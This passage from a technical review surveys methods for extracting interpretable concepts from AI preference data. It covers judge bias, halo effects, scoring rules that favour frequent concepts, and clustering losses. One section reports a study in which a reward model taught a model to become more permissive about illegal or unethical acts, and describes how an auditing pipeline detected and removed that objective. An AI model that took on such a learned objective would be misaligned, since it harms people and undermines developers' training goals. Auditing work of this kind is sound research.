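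On two Reddit datasets, about academic life and legal problems, GPT-5.1 agreed with users on only about 30% of pairs. "Choose the better response" would therefore score well below chance, and "choose the worse response" would score about 70%. A pipeline could then report that Reddit users like unhelpful answers, when they actually have a different idea of what helps. For example, Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 preferred longer and more formal academic advice than users did. Still, agreement this far below chance requires either a very consistent difference in taste or an error in how the labels were coded.

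People who check concepts can make the same kind of mistake. Zhong and colleagues found that women's accounts of happy moments mentioned children or family more often than men's. They warned that raters who associate women's activities with family might see such mentions where there are none. Their language-model validator also tended to overstate differences. By its ratings, the share of reviews complaining about legroom differed by 38 percentage points between two airlines, compared with 16 by human ratings. Some of this overstatement may have arisen because the researchers picked findings that were already strong by the validator's ratings.

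### Halo effects

Discretion also affects specific concepts when the validator judges several at once. In psychology, the halo effect is the influence of a general impression on judgments of separate qualities, as when a teacher who likes an essay's argument also marks its spelling too generously.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked for this in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult Chatbot Arena prompts. Four judge models compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, which they were told to keep separate, and then gave an overall verdict. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93, so the five scores carried little more information than one. Some of this overlap must be real, because a stronger model tends to write answers that are both more correct and more complete.

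They also tried to predict each overall verdict from the five scores. The scores left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it didn't reason first. The judges' verdicts depended heavily on something the written criteria didn't capture.

A better way to isolate halo is to remove real quality first. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models grade 977 Brazilian exam essays on five skills, then measured how strongly the sub-scores still correlated after accounting for each essay's quality and each judge's strictness. The average correlation was 0.26. For six cheaper judges, scoring each skill in a separate call roughly halved the median correlation, from 0.31 to 0.16. Human graders show halo too. On two sets of English essays, no model showed more of it than the more susceptible of two trained human graders, although Sunkavalli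 regards that comparison as unresolved.

Even a slight halo effect can badly distort the measurements for a rare concept. Suppose the validator checks "names the form to file", which applies to 40 of the 10,000 pairs in the running example, in the same batch as "clearer" and "more helpful". On 2% of the other 9,960 pairs, it votes for whichever response seems better overall instead of voting "not relevant". That adds 199 mistaken votes, of which about 139 match the label. The concept's measured prevalence rises from 0.4% to 2.4%, and its measured accuracy falls from 90% to 73%. Only one vote in six now comes from a pair about forms, so both figures mostly reflect the validator's general preferences.

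ICAI's validator judges principles in batches to save money. Findeis and colleagues acknowledged that one judgment might influence the next. They expected the effect to be weaker when a model compares two responses than when it scores one, and found the results reliable enough on their datasets. Sunkavalli's evidence comes from essays given absolute scores, so it can't establish whether one judgment influences the next in comparisons.

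*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that adding criteria creates more ways for them to interfere with each other. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) scores one criterion per call by default. Scoring criteria separately may not fully solve the problem. When Feuer and colleagues did this, the raw scores changed a great deal but the ranking of models stayed the same. The validator also still has to decide what "clearer" means.

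### ICAI's tests with known and reversed preferences

Findeis and colleagues tested whether data can overcome these preferences by choosing labels that a language model would find neutral, agreeable or objectionable. They generated three artificial datasets of 30 pairs, each based on three known rules:

- The orthogonal dataset used arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs and lemon ice cream over raspberry.
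- The aligned dataset favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers.
- The unaligned dataset contained the aligned pairs with every label reversed.

They then did the same with human judgments from AlpacaEval, using the original labels and a copy with the labels flipped. GPT-4o wrote the principles from 65 pairs, and both GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 tried to label 65 unseen pairs with them. The artificial datasets were too small to split, so those tests reused the pairs the principles came from.

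The comparison methods were the default annotator and a version of PopAlign. PopAlign reads two responses, writes principles for what would make a response good or bad, and then chooses between the two. Because it is given no labels, its principles come from the model's existing preferences and the text of the responses.

| Labels | Model applying the principles | Default, no principles | PopAlign | ICAI |
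|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | GPT-3.5 | 38% | 39% | 87% |
| Aligned | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Unaligned | GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval, original | GPT-4o | 73% | 69% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | GPT-4o | 27% | 30% | 66% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | GPT-3.5 | 36% | 34% | 39% |

The orthogonal, unaligned and flipped results show that data can override the model's own preferences. GPT-4o would normally choose the other response on most flipped pairs, yet with ICAI's principles it matched 66% of the labels. In a repeat test on 324 unseen pairs, it matched 61%, compared with 34% for the default annotator.

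Overriding the model's own preferences depended mainly on testing the candidate rules against the labels. When Findeis and colleagues skipped that step and picked rules at random, accuracy fell from 66% to 41% on flipped AlpacaEval and from 84% to 31% on the unaligned dataset. To suggest unwelcome rules, the proposer also needed a prompt that asks for bad traits. Without that prompt, accuracy on the unaligned dataset fell to 63%, though the runs varied widely.

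Flipping the labels mostly changed the direction of the principles, not their breadth. Principles from the flipped AlpacaEval runs included "lacks depth in analysis" and "uses simpler, less engaging language", which are familiar generic concepts in reverse. So a pipeline can respond correctly to the labels and still return concepts that would fit almost any dataset.

Surprising labels may also make the proposer more specific. In the artificial data, the prompts in all the truthfulness pairs asked for the capital of the United States. The principles in the three published lists from the aligned data mentioned correct facts or common knowledge but never the capital. The best list from the unaligned data included "provides incorrect details about the US capital". This fits the Bayesian picture, since the proposer has little reason to look for a narrower explanation when a generic one already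 predicts the labels. But three published lists per dataset are too few to establish a pattern.

GPT-3.5's result on flipped AlpacaEval shows that a model's own preferences can override written principles. It was given the same lists of principles as GPT-4o, some of which explicitly instructed it to select responses with "incorrect or nonsensical logic". It matched only 39% of the flipped labels, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it chose the response that people had originally preferred more often than not. On the larger test it reached 54%.

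On the original AlpacaEval labels, the model reached 68% reconstruction accuracy with ICAI's principles, which came from those labels. It reached 69% with PopAlign's principles, which didn't come from the labels, and 73% with no principles. Reconstruction accuracy can't show whether a principle describes the annotators if the model would have made the same choices without it. Findeis and colleagues list this as a limitation. It applies to most of the generic concepts that pipelines return, because developers train models to be clear, helpful and accurate. Running the proposer without data is one way to find out which concepts it would have suggested anyway.

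### What newer models change

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now old models, and GPT-3.5's failure to follow principles that conflict with its preferences is probably a poor guide to current models. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku already did better at the time. Using the best list of principles that GPT-4o had written for the flipped labels, Opus matched 59% of those labels, up from 24% by default, and Haiku matched 60%, up from 37%.

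Following instructions more closely doesn't help a judge when a principle gives none. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people about as often as GPT-4o had on AlpacaEval, so an empty principle would still look accurate. The datasets differ, so the comparison is not precise. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that newer judges still share errors when a criterion depends on unstated conventions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reports that judges handle ambiguous criteria poorly and that small changes in a criterion's wording can change their verdicts.

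The limits on proposing concepts have loosened more. Current models can read hundreds of pairs in one prompt, so a pipeline that still shows them one pair at a time discards evidence they need to propose a specific concept. Stronger models also propose better concepts, but the proposals still need testing. In Zhong and colleagues' benchmark of differences with known answers, replacing a GPT-3.5-era proposer with GPT-4 raised the share of correct descriptions from 12% to 27%. Without a validator to choose among its suggestions, GPT-4 was right only 8% of the time.

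Upgrading the validator can change the results. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that every upgrade changed how strictly the model graded. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points out of 1,000. If upgrades also change how strictly validators judge whether a concept applies, the concept's measured prevalence could differ between two runs on identical data.

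## Scoring rules that reward frequency

Most pipelines rank candidate concepts by a score that rises with prevalence, so a change in measured prevalence can change which concepts they return. The ranking may leave a specific concept off the list even if the proposer suggests it and the validator judges it correctly on every pair. How heavily rarity counts against a concept depends on the score.

### How each score depends on prevalence

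Take *N* preference pairs and a concept with prevalence *r* and accuracy *a*. The validator votes on *N·r* of the pairs, and a share *a* of those votes match the label. ICAI ranks principles by correct votes minus incorrect ones:

net votes = *N·r·a* − *N·r*·(1 − *a*) = *N·r*·(2*a* − 1)

The factor 2*a* − 1 measures how much better the concept does than guessing. It is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a concept that is always right. In the running example of 10,000 pairs, "clearer" gets 7,000 × 0.2 = 1,400 net votes and "names the form to file" gets 40 × 0.8 = 32. Perfect accuracy would only raise the second concept's total to 40, and "clearer" would still score higher with an accuracy of 50.3%.

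The classification accuracy that Zhong and colleagues used in 2022 looks different but gives the same ranking. A pair counts as one half if the validator's answers in the two orders cancel out. If that happens whenever the concept doesn't separate the texts, the score is:

classification accuracy = *r·a* + (1 − *r*)/2 = ½ + *r*·(2*a* − 1)/2

Their sample of 400 pairs puts rare concepts at a further disadvantage. In the tax example, it would contain only 1.6 of the 40 form pairs on average. About one sample in five would contain none, and the form would then score exactly one half, the same as a meaningless hypothesis would.

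Other pipelines use the difference in frequency, which for preference data is the share of preferred responses with the concept minus the share of rejected responses with it. Pairs where both responses have the concept, or neither does, cancel out. The difference is therefore *r·a* − *r*·(1 − *a*), or *r*·(2*a* − 1), which gives the same ranking again.

Significance tests penalise rarity less. If a concept had nothing to do with the labels, each vote would be a coin toss, and the net votes would vary around zero with a standard deviation of √(*N·r*). Dividing by that gives the test statistic:

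test statistic = (2*a* − 1)·√(*N·r*)

By convention, a result is significant if this number is above about 2 or below about -2. "Clearer" scores 16.7 and the form scores 5.1, so both are well past that threshold. "Clearer" still scores higher, but by a factor of three instead of 44.

Whether a regression coefficient rewards frequency depends on its units. Suppose a concept is coded +1 if the first response shows it more strongly, −1 if the second does and 0 otherwise, with the responses in random order. In a simple linear regression, a change from 0 to 1 raises the first response's predicted chance of winning by *a* − ½, whatever the prevalence. But analysts often report the effect of a change of one standard deviation, so that they can compare variables on different scales. The standard deviation here is √*r*, so the effect becomes (*a* − ½)·√*r*, and a rare concept looks weak again.

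| Score | Formula | "Clearer" | "Names the form" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *a* | 60% | 90% |
| Regression coefficient | *a* − ½ | 10 points | 40 points |
| Coefficient per standard deviation | (*a* − ½)·√*r* | 8.4 points | 2.5 points |
| Test statistic | (2*a* − 1)·√(*N·r*) | 16.7 | 5.1 |
| Net votes | *N·r*·(2*a* − 1) | 1,400 | 32 |
| Difference in frequency | *r*·(2*a* − 1) | 14 points | 0.3 points |
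| Classification accuracy | ½ + *r*·(2*a* − 1)/2 | 0.570 | 0.502 |

Only accuracy and the plain regression coefficient put the form first.

### ICAI's ranking on Chatbot Arena

Findeis and colleagues published the accuracy and prevalence of 19 hand-picked principles, including results on 5,115 Chatbot Arena pairs. The formulas above turn those figures into scores. Where annotators disliked a property, the table reverses the principle and assumes that the validator would reverse its votes too.

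| Principle | Accuracy | Prevalence | Net votes | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 57.1% | 97.1% | 705 | 10.0 |
| Provides a numbered list | 62.3% | 45.5% | 573 | 11.9 |
| Is *not* overly general and vague | 73.2% | 9.6% | 228 | 10.3 |
| Does *not* introduce ambiguity about the assistant's nature | 67.0% | 3.5% | 61 | 4.5 |

Excessive length is about three times as important as avoiding vagueness when measured by net votes, but the test statistic shows almost equally strong evidence for the two, slightly stronger for vagueness. Length has a high total because it distinguishes the answers in nearly every pair. It is also a confounder, since longer answers differ in other ways too.

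ICAI would not return the vagueness principle under its default settings, which discard any principle relevant to less than 10% of the pairs. Findeis and colleagues explain that this avoids "overly specific principles that do not generalize", but the preference for less vague responses does generalise. Annotators also chose the less vague response in about 70% of the relevant pairs in AlpacaEval and 74% in PRISM. The principle was relevant to 16% and 23% of the pairs in those datasets, so it would pass the cut-off there.

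A percentage is a poor measure of the amount of evidence. In the main AlpacaEval experiments, ICAI learned from 65 pairs, so a 10% cut-off required only seven votes. On 5,115 pairs, the same cut-off requires 512 votes. It would discard the principle about the assistant's nature, even though that principle has 179 votes and a test statistic well above the usual threshold.

"Not vague" is a broad and somewhat evaluative concept, so its removal shows a bias against rare concepts rather than specific ones. The principle about the assistant's nature is a better example of a specific concept that the cut-off removes, because it describes a particular chatbot fault that a developer could fix.

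ICAI also drops principles that do worse than guessing, rather than reversing them. If the proposer writes "select the vaguer response" and never writes the opposite, the final list will contain no principle about vagueness, however strongly annotators dislike it.

Short lists also favour frequent principles. Findeis and colleagues usually kept five principles, because longer lists brought little improvement on artificial data with three underlying rules. Real annotators may have dozens of reasons, and a ranking by net votes will fill the five places with the most frequent ones.

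To study biases, Findeis and colleagues tested 400 candidate principles on 1,000 pairs, then chose among them by hand instead of using the automatic ranking. Their choices included some principles that were irrelevant to most of the data. They found no direct evidence of social or cultural biases, such as those about gender or minorities, and thought this was likely because the datasets were small and the constitutions focused on broadly applicable principles. To find such biases, they recommend also looking at lower-ranked principles that predict choices well in particular subsets of the data. The form would score far better if the pipeline used only tax questions or gave them more weight.

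### One dataset scored two ways

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) ranked the same extracted concepts by two scores and got very different lists. The concepts were values that Anthropic's assistant Claude expresses in conversation, such as "clarity" or "patient autonomy". The study started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment. A Claude model read each conversation and named the values in the assistant's replies, in one to four words each. This produced 3,307 different values, with about four mentions per conversation.

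The most common values were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). These five made up nearly a quarter of all mentions, while three quarters of the values appeared less than 0.04% of the time. A reader who saw only the top of this list would learn little about Claude that wasn't already obvious.

Huang and colleagues also measured which values were unusually common in particular tasks, using a statistic called the adjusted residual:

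residual = (*O* − *E*) ÷ √(*E*·(1 − *p*ᵥ)·(1 − *p*ₜ))

*O* is the number of times a value appears with a task. *E* is the number expected if the two were unrelated, which is the value's total times the task's total, divided by the grand total. *p*ᵥ and *p*ₜ are the value's and the task's shares of the grand total.

In an invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 mentions come from conversations about history. "Helpfulness" has 6,000 mentions, 60 of them in those conversations, and "historical accuracy" has 200 mentions, 40 of them in those conversations. Helpfulness ranks first there by raw count, but 60 is the number expected by chance, so its residual is 0. The expected number for historical accuracy is 2, so its residual is 27.

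The real results followed this pattern. "Historical accuracy" had a residual of 24.55 for analysis of controversial historical events, far above the significance threshold of 4.33. "Healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" stood out in relationship advice, and "human agency" stood out in discussions of technology ethics. The raw data already contained all of these values, so the ranking, rather than the extraction model, had hidden them.

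The adjusted residual still somewhat favours common values because, like other test statistics, it grows with the square root of the count. In the invented example, a value with 2,000 mentions and the same twentyfold excess in history conversations would have a residual of 86 instead of 27. One of the highest residuals in the study, 271.38, was for Claude expressing "efficiency" when the user did. "Efficiency" is generic and was the sixth most common value overall, but the association is real. Claude and the user both expressed it in 0.95% of conversations, compared with about 0.2% expected from how often each expressed it overall.

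Residuals also leave out what all the contexts share, because they measure how one kind of conversation differs from the rest. The shared behaviour appears in the raw counts, which describe Claude in general. Huang and colleagues found that transparency, helpfulness and thoroughness varied least from task to task. They considered removing ordinary helpfulness from the analysis but kept it because such values are a large part of how Claude behaves.

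The raw counts also depend on the extraction method. Huang and colleagues warn that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness because its own training emphasised it. Helpfulness also fell from 23.4% to 2.5% with a second prompt, which limited extraction to values the assistant stated explicitly and excluded the politeness and professionalism that anyone would expect of an assistant. Both changes were made at once, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

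Six human annotators checked 80 conversations between them, looking for missing values and for values that the conversation didn't support, and agreed with the extracted values in 98.8% of cases. Their agreement shows that the extracted values were correct, but not that they were specific. "Helpful" is a correct description of almost any useful reply, so a list of generic values would pass this test. The researchers didn't measure how often the annotators agreed with one another.

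A blunter remedy is to delete common concepts. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026), which studies how language models imitate people's search queries, does this with a filter that works in the opposite direction to ICAI's cut-off. The filter treats a concept as generic if log(*N* ÷ *n*) is below 1.5, where *n* of the *N* documents contain it. If the logarithm is natural, that means any concept in more than about 22% of documents. The filter makes exceptions for concepts that other evidence supports, such as a human annotator's confirmation. Without such exceptions, a similar rule for preference data would delete Markdown formatting from the Chatbot Arena results, despite its large effect.

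### Scoring only what is still unexplained

Net votes and residuals score each concept separately, so several versions of one idea can all rank highly. On Chatbot Arena, the reverse of "is more concise and structured" would get 694 net votes, almost as many as "is overly lengthy". The two express much the same preference and would take two places on a list of five.

An alternative is to credit each new concept only with what the concepts already on the list don't explain. In a regression, a single concept explains a share *r*·(2*a* − 1)² of the variation in the labels, which is 2.8% for "clearer" and 0.26% for the form. If "clearer" is already on the list, a paraphrase that separates the same pairs in the same direction would get another 1,400 net votes but explain nothing more. The form would rank above the paraphrase, provided that "clearer" doesn't already account for the same choices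 as the form.

This scoring removes repetition but still favours frequent concepts. If "friendlier" were unrelated to clarity, then with a prevalence of 50% and an accuracy of 55% it would explain 0.5% of the variation, and the pipeline would select it before the form. The pipeline selects a rare concept only after it runs out of broad ones that explain more of the variation.

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, built a pipeline called Obj-Disco on this principle. It describes what a reward model teaches another model during training. The input is a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved as training progresses, and the output is a weighted list of "objectives" such as "increase response length and verbosity". It repeats four steps:

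1. Predict the reward from the objectives found so far, and measure the error on 100 random prompts.
2. Show the proposer the 25 prompts with the largest errors, three at a time, along with the responses from each checkpoint and the objectives already on the list. The proposer suggests two new objectives per batch.
3. Select the candidate that reduces the prediction error most.
4. Keep it only if other judge models score it similarly and its average score follows a smooth trend over training.

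The second step changes both what the proposer reads and how the pipeline scores its suggestions. A random sample rarely contains enough similar cases for the proposer to find a specific explanation. If the current list fails on tax questions in particular, the prompts with large errors will include more of them than a random sample would.

Chen and colleagues first tested Obj-Disco on rewards they had built from three known objectives. They trained a new model on the objectives it found, then divided that model's reward by the reward of a model trained on the original signal. Obj-Disco was the only method whose ratio consistently exceeded 90%, both in this test and with real reward models. However, the ratio compares total rewards rather than improvements, so even an untrained model could score well above zero.

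The known objectives were also generic: thoroughness, clarity and family-friendly language for summaries, and thoroughness, ethics and clarity for dialogue. Recovering them shows that the method can reproduce a reward made of broad concepts, but not that it can find narrow ones. When the researchers asked for five objectives instead of three, the first three closely matched the known ones, and the other two were related or possibly narrower. This fits the prediction that specific concepts come late, although it is only one example.

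A safety test provides better evidence about specific concepts. Chen and colleagues trained a model on prompts from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, using a reward model designed to favour helpful answers. In one of the resulting lists of objectives, specific and clear practical advice had a weight of 0.35, length had 0.27, and being more permissive about "illegal or unethical acts" had 0.08. A developer most needed to know about the last objective, but it had the smallest weight.

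They ran each method 34 times, and a language model judge checked whether any of the objectives were misaligned.

| Method | Runs that found a misaligned objective |
|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | 58.8% |
| Obj-Disco choosing from 15 prepared objectives | 44.1% |
| Obj-Disco with random prompts | 32.4% |
| Obj-Disco choosing from 3 prepared objectives | 23.5% |
| Proposing and filtering objectives in rounds | 20.6% |
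| Proposing the whole list at once | 0% |

The comparison with random prompts isolates the effect of choosing prompts with large errors. The rate nearly doubled, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). The proposer that wrote its whole list at once returned objectives such as "enhance factual accuracy and informative detail", a generic answer that a model could give without reading the responses.

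Obj-Disco still missed the problem in about four runs out of ten, and different runs returned different lists. It also needs a numerical reward and access to the checkpoints, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. But its findings can help fix a model. Chen and colleagues replaced an objective about detailed descriptions of illegal activity with one that discouraged harmful advice, and retrained the model. Ten runs of Obj-Disco on the retrained model found no misaligned objective. If each run still had a 58.8% chance of finding one, ten misses in a row would be very unlikely.

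### The case for rewarding frequency

The main argument for rewarding frequency is that rare concepts often look accurate by chance. Suppose a pipeline tests 400 meaningless concepts and each applies to three pairs. Each concept has a one in eight chance of matching all three labels, so about 50 will be 100% accurate. A ranking by accuracy would fill the list with them.

Three of the 19 principles from Findeis and colleagues each had 100% accuracy on the 648 AlpacaEval pairs but applied to no more than about three of those pairs.

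| Principle | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not consider personal preferences | 100% (about 3 pairs) | 42.4% | 50.5% |
| Presents ambiguous or non-committal language | 100% (about 1 pair) | 30.4% | 46.8% |
| Introduces ambiguity about the assistant's nature | 100% (about 1 pair) | 33.0% | 44.0% |

None of these results held up on the larger datasets. Annotators may differ between datasets, but one pair isn't enough to show what AlpacaEval's annotators prefer. In the last row, ranking by accuracy would suggest that AlpacaEval's annotators like ambiguity about the assistant's nature, which people on Chatbot Arena clearly dislike.

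Frequency also matters for prediction, so net votes suit ICAI's goal of reproducing as many labels as possible. In the running example, following "clearer" would get 700 more labels right than guessing, and following the form principle would get 16 more. A developer who can include only one of these principles should choose "clearer".

Ranking by frequency works well when the right answer describes most of the data. Zhong and colleagues tested their 2022 system on 54 classification datasets for which people had already described the positive class, for example as texts about sports. A GPT-3 proposer with no special training got close to the human description in 4 of the 54 cases. Adding a validator that ranked the proposals by classification accuracy raised this to 17. The human descriptions applied to whole classes, so a score that favoured frequent concepts was likely to favour the right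 ones. The same score would be less suited to finding an unusual reason behind a few hundred choices.

### Filtering out noise in other ways

A pipeline can guard against chance results without ranking by frequency. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) describes a procedure for experiments in which people write free-text answers. It tests many learned concepts for an effect, using statistics that correct for reporting only the strongest ones. A language model then checks each concept's description, such as "discussion of politics", on texts not used in the discovery. A rare concept can pass both checks if there is enough data on it.

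Another approach, used in *Parallel LLM Reasoning for Bias-Resilient, Robust Conceptual Abstraction* (2026), is to rank concepts by a weighted sum of three measures: the share of documents that support the concept, the similarity between its claims and the quoted evidence, and its stability across runs. The stated aim is to avoid "simple frequency dominance", but frequency still adds to the total, and stability may also favour generic concepts. If the proposer's training makes "clear" a likely suggestion, that concept will appear in many runs, supported by much the same documents.

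A simpler option is to rank concepts by the lowest plausible accuracy given their votes, measured as the lower end of a 95% Wilson confidence interval. The interval is wide for a few votes and narrow for thousands, so the score penalises weak evidence rather than rarity itself.

| Concept | Votes | Accuracy | Lowest plausible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the form to file (invented) | 40 | 90% | 77% |
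| Is *not* overly general and vague (Arena) | 491 | 73% | 69% |
| Does *not* introduce ambiguity about the assistant's nature (Arena) | 179 | 67% | 60% |
| Clearer (invented) | 7,000 | 60% | 59% |
| Is overly lengthy and lacks brevity (Arena) | 4,967 | 57% | 56% |
| Does not consider personal preferences (AlpacaEval) | 3 | 100% | 44% |

This order puts the form first and the chance result last, which none of the scores in the first table would do reliably. But the top ten concepts might together explain only a small part of the data, so a developer would still need a second list ranked by net votes to see what a reward model will mostly learn. With hundreds of candidates, some meaningless ones will also pass a 95% standard by chance, so the interval has to be wider, which means a rare concept needs more votes to qualify.

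## Clustering, feature dictionaries and naming

Most pipelines shorten their list of candidate concepts before scoring, because testing every candidate on every pair takes a lot of compute. This step can remove a specific concept that the proposer generated, so the scoring rule never ranks it. Pipelines built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can also lose specific concepts, both because the dictionary has a limited size and when a language model names the features.

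### Merging similar rules

ICAI's proposer writes rules for one pair at a time, so many of the rules are nearly identical. At four rules per pair, 1,000 pairs would give the validator 4,000 rules to test. ICAI therefore groups the rules with k-means and keeps one, chosen at random, from each group.

K-means groups the rules to minimise the total squared distance between each rule and the centre of its group. A rule that the proposer has written hundreds of times contributes a lot to that total, and so does a rule whose meaning is far from all the others. A rule that appears twice and is close in meaning to a popular one contributes very little, so it will usually end up in the popular rule's group. This applies to many specific rules. For example, "Names the form to file" is one way of providing specific detail, so its embedding is probably similar to that of the broader rule about specific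 detail. An unusual rule, such as the one about hashtags from AlpacaEval, is more likely to get its own group.

In an invented example, one group contains 20 rules. The last three columns show how each rule would perform if the validator tested it on the running example's 10,000 pairs.

| Rule | Copies in the group | Chance of surviving | Pairs separated | Accuracy | Lowest plausible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
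| Provides specific detail | 14 | 70% | 5,000 | 56% | 55% |
| Names the form to file | 3 | 15% | 40 | 90% | 77% |
| Cites the statute | 2 | 10% | 30 | 90% | 74% |
| Gives the deadline | 1 | 5% | 50 | 80% | 67% |

In seven runs out of ten, the pipeline keeps "provides specific detail" and discards all three specific rules. It never keeps more than one of them. Every specific rule would rank above the generic one if rules were ranked by their lowest plausible accuracy, but ICAI discards rules before it tests any. A rule's chance of surviving depends on how often the proposer wrote it, so the proposer's tendency to suggest generic concepts affects both which rules are proposed and which are kept.

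Findeis and colleagues advise against using too few groups, because good principles "may never be tested", but note that more groups can leave duplicates that need another filter. In their study of biases, they used 400 groups so that the candidates would include principles that apply to only a small part of the data.

They also ran ICAI without merging, six times on each of four datasets. The figures show how many of the labels the resulting principles reproduced, with the standard deviation across runs.

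| Dataset | With merging | Without merging |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 86.7% (±8.4) | 80.0% (±17.0) |
| Aligned | 92.2% (±6.9) | 93.9% (±8.8) |
| Unaligned | 84.4% (±9.8) | 83.9% (±8.3) |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | 66.4% (±7.7) | 70.0% (±2.9) |

Neither version is clearly better, since every change is small compared with the variation between runs. The paper's text contradicts its table on the direction of the change for the orthogonal and aligned datasets, but its explanation fits the table. Findeis and colleagues suggest that repeating a principle helps a model follow it when it conflicts with the model's own preferences, as on flipped AlpacaEval, and that a more varied list helps when there is no conflict.

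This experiment can't show whether merging removes specific concepts, because restoring "names the form to file" would affect at most 0.4% of the labels in the running example, far less than the variation between runs.

Grouping the preference pairs before writing principles might preserve more of the specific concepts. Findeis and colleagues describe a 2024 MIT thesis by Timothy Kostolansky that uses this order, with principles written for each group. If one group consisted mainly of tax questions, the proposer would get the repeated evidence needed to suggest a specific explanation. Based on their ablations, Findeis and colleagues doubt that more emphasis on clustering would give more representative principles. However, their experiment removed the grouping of rules and didn't test the grouping of pairs.

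ICAI can also merge principles after testing them, in an optional last step that groups the top principles and keeps the highest-ranked one from each group. This is better than choosing at random, but the ranking uses net votes, so in the example it would keep "provides specific detail", with 600 net votes, over the form, with 32. A safer rule would merge two principles only if they vote the same way on mostly the same pairs. "Clearer" and "easier to follow" would probably merge under that rule, while the form and "provides specific detail" would stay separate. However, the validator would have to test every candidate first, which merging is meant to avoid.

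### Summaries of the most common differences

Jiang and colleagues compared their SAE pipeline with two baselines, which compress the candidates by writing new descriptions. Both baselines are designed to find the most common differences.

The summarising baseline processes its lists of differences in batches of 100 prompts. Its instructions are to report the key patterns in each batch with a rough frequency, such as "seen in 20% of examples". A final prompt turns the batch summaries into at most ten hypotheses. A difference that occurs in ten of 1,000 prompts will appear about once per batch, so it is unlikely to count as a key pattern in any of them. The final prompt doesn't include the full lists, so the baseline can't add up the ten cases.

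In the clustering baseline, a language model reads the five differences closest to the centre of each of the ten groups, which are the most typical ones, and then names the group. If a group contains remarks about statutes, forms and deadlines among hundreds of other remarks about detail, the five may include none of these. Even if they include all three, "provides specific detail" is the obvious phrase that covers them. Under the prompt, the model has to identify both what makes the group distinct and its common theme, but in a mixed group the common theme is broad.

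### What a small dictionary keeps

An SAE doesn't choose between phrases, because its features have no names during training. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the average reconstruction error as small as possible. Peng and colleagues define this error as the squared distance between the original embedding and the rebuilt one. Suppose that a difference between responses appears in a share *r* of the pairs and shifts the embedding by a distance *s*. A feature that captures it fully reduces the average error by about:

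reduction = *r*·*s*²

This approximation ignores overlap between features, but it shows why a small dictionary favours common differences. The reduction in error is proportional to prevalence, as net votes are. "Names the form to file" occurs in 0.4% of pairs, so it would have to shift the embedding five times as far as a difference found in 10% of pairs to reduce the error by the same amount.

The bias is milder than in ICAI because the square of a difference's strength also counts, so a rare difference can get its own feature if it changes the response enough. The proposer's prior has no influence at this stage because no language model is suggesting phrases. A vague quality like "helpful" gets a feature only if it shifts the embedding in a consistent direction.

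Similar concepts can still merge. Suppose the statute, the form and the deadline each shift the embedding by a distance of 1. Half of the squared shift is common to all responses with more specific detail, and the other half is unique to each concept. A feature for the common half is useful in 5,000 of the 10,000 pairs, so it reduces the error by 0.5 × 50% = 0.25. After that, a feature for the form's unique half, which is useful in only 0.4% of pairs, reduces the error by 0.5 × 0.4% = 0.002. A small dictionary will fill up with features that reduce the error more long before it includes this one.

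Movva and colleagues used a small dictionary in WIMHF for every dataset, with 32 features and an average of four active per pair. During training, the SAE keeps the largest feature values across a batch of pairs and sets the rest to zero. A pair with several strong differences can therefore have more than four active features, and a pair with only weak differences may have fewer.

The first eight of the 32 features form a coarse prefix. Training minimises the sum of two errors, one from rebuilding the embedding with only those eight and the other from rebuilding it with all 32. Because the first eight affect both errors, they have to capture the most common or strongest differences, and the remaining 24 can add finer ones. This is meant to give a mixture of coarse and detailed features that depends less on the exact dictionary size.

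Movva and colleagues chose these settings by measuring how much the features repeated one another and how many had a statistically significant name. Larger dictionaries produced more redundant and less interpretable features, with little improvement in predicting preferences. They conclude that responses differ in a small number of specific ways. They also say a more diverse dataset may need more features in total, and very long responses may need more active features per pair.

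These are good reasons for a small dictionary if the goal is to describe most of a dataset. But neither measure would show that a rare concept was missing, and a concept that affects 0.4% of pairs can hardly change prediction accuracy. On average, four of the 32 features are active in each pair, so the average feature is active in 12.5% of pairs. Movva and colleagues describe a sample of 20 features from five datasets, with prevalence ranging from 4% to 45%.

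The lowest figure is for a fairly specific concept from PRISM, "directly addresses abortion prompt with substantive info". PRISM responses often differed in whether they engaged with a question at all, which probably shifts the embedding a lot. Common differences can also be specific. Sustainability separated 13% of pairs in Community Alignment because of how that dataset's responses were written, but few other datasets would have a feature for it.

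Pooling several datasets makes such concepts less likely to get a feature. If a concept separates 13% of pairs in one of three equally large datasets and none in the others, it separates about 4% of the pooled pairs. Wedgwood and colleagues trained a single 32-feature SAE on Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and PRISM together. They argue that this uses the data more efficiently when one language model has judged all the pairs. However, pooling also favours differences that occur in all three datasets.

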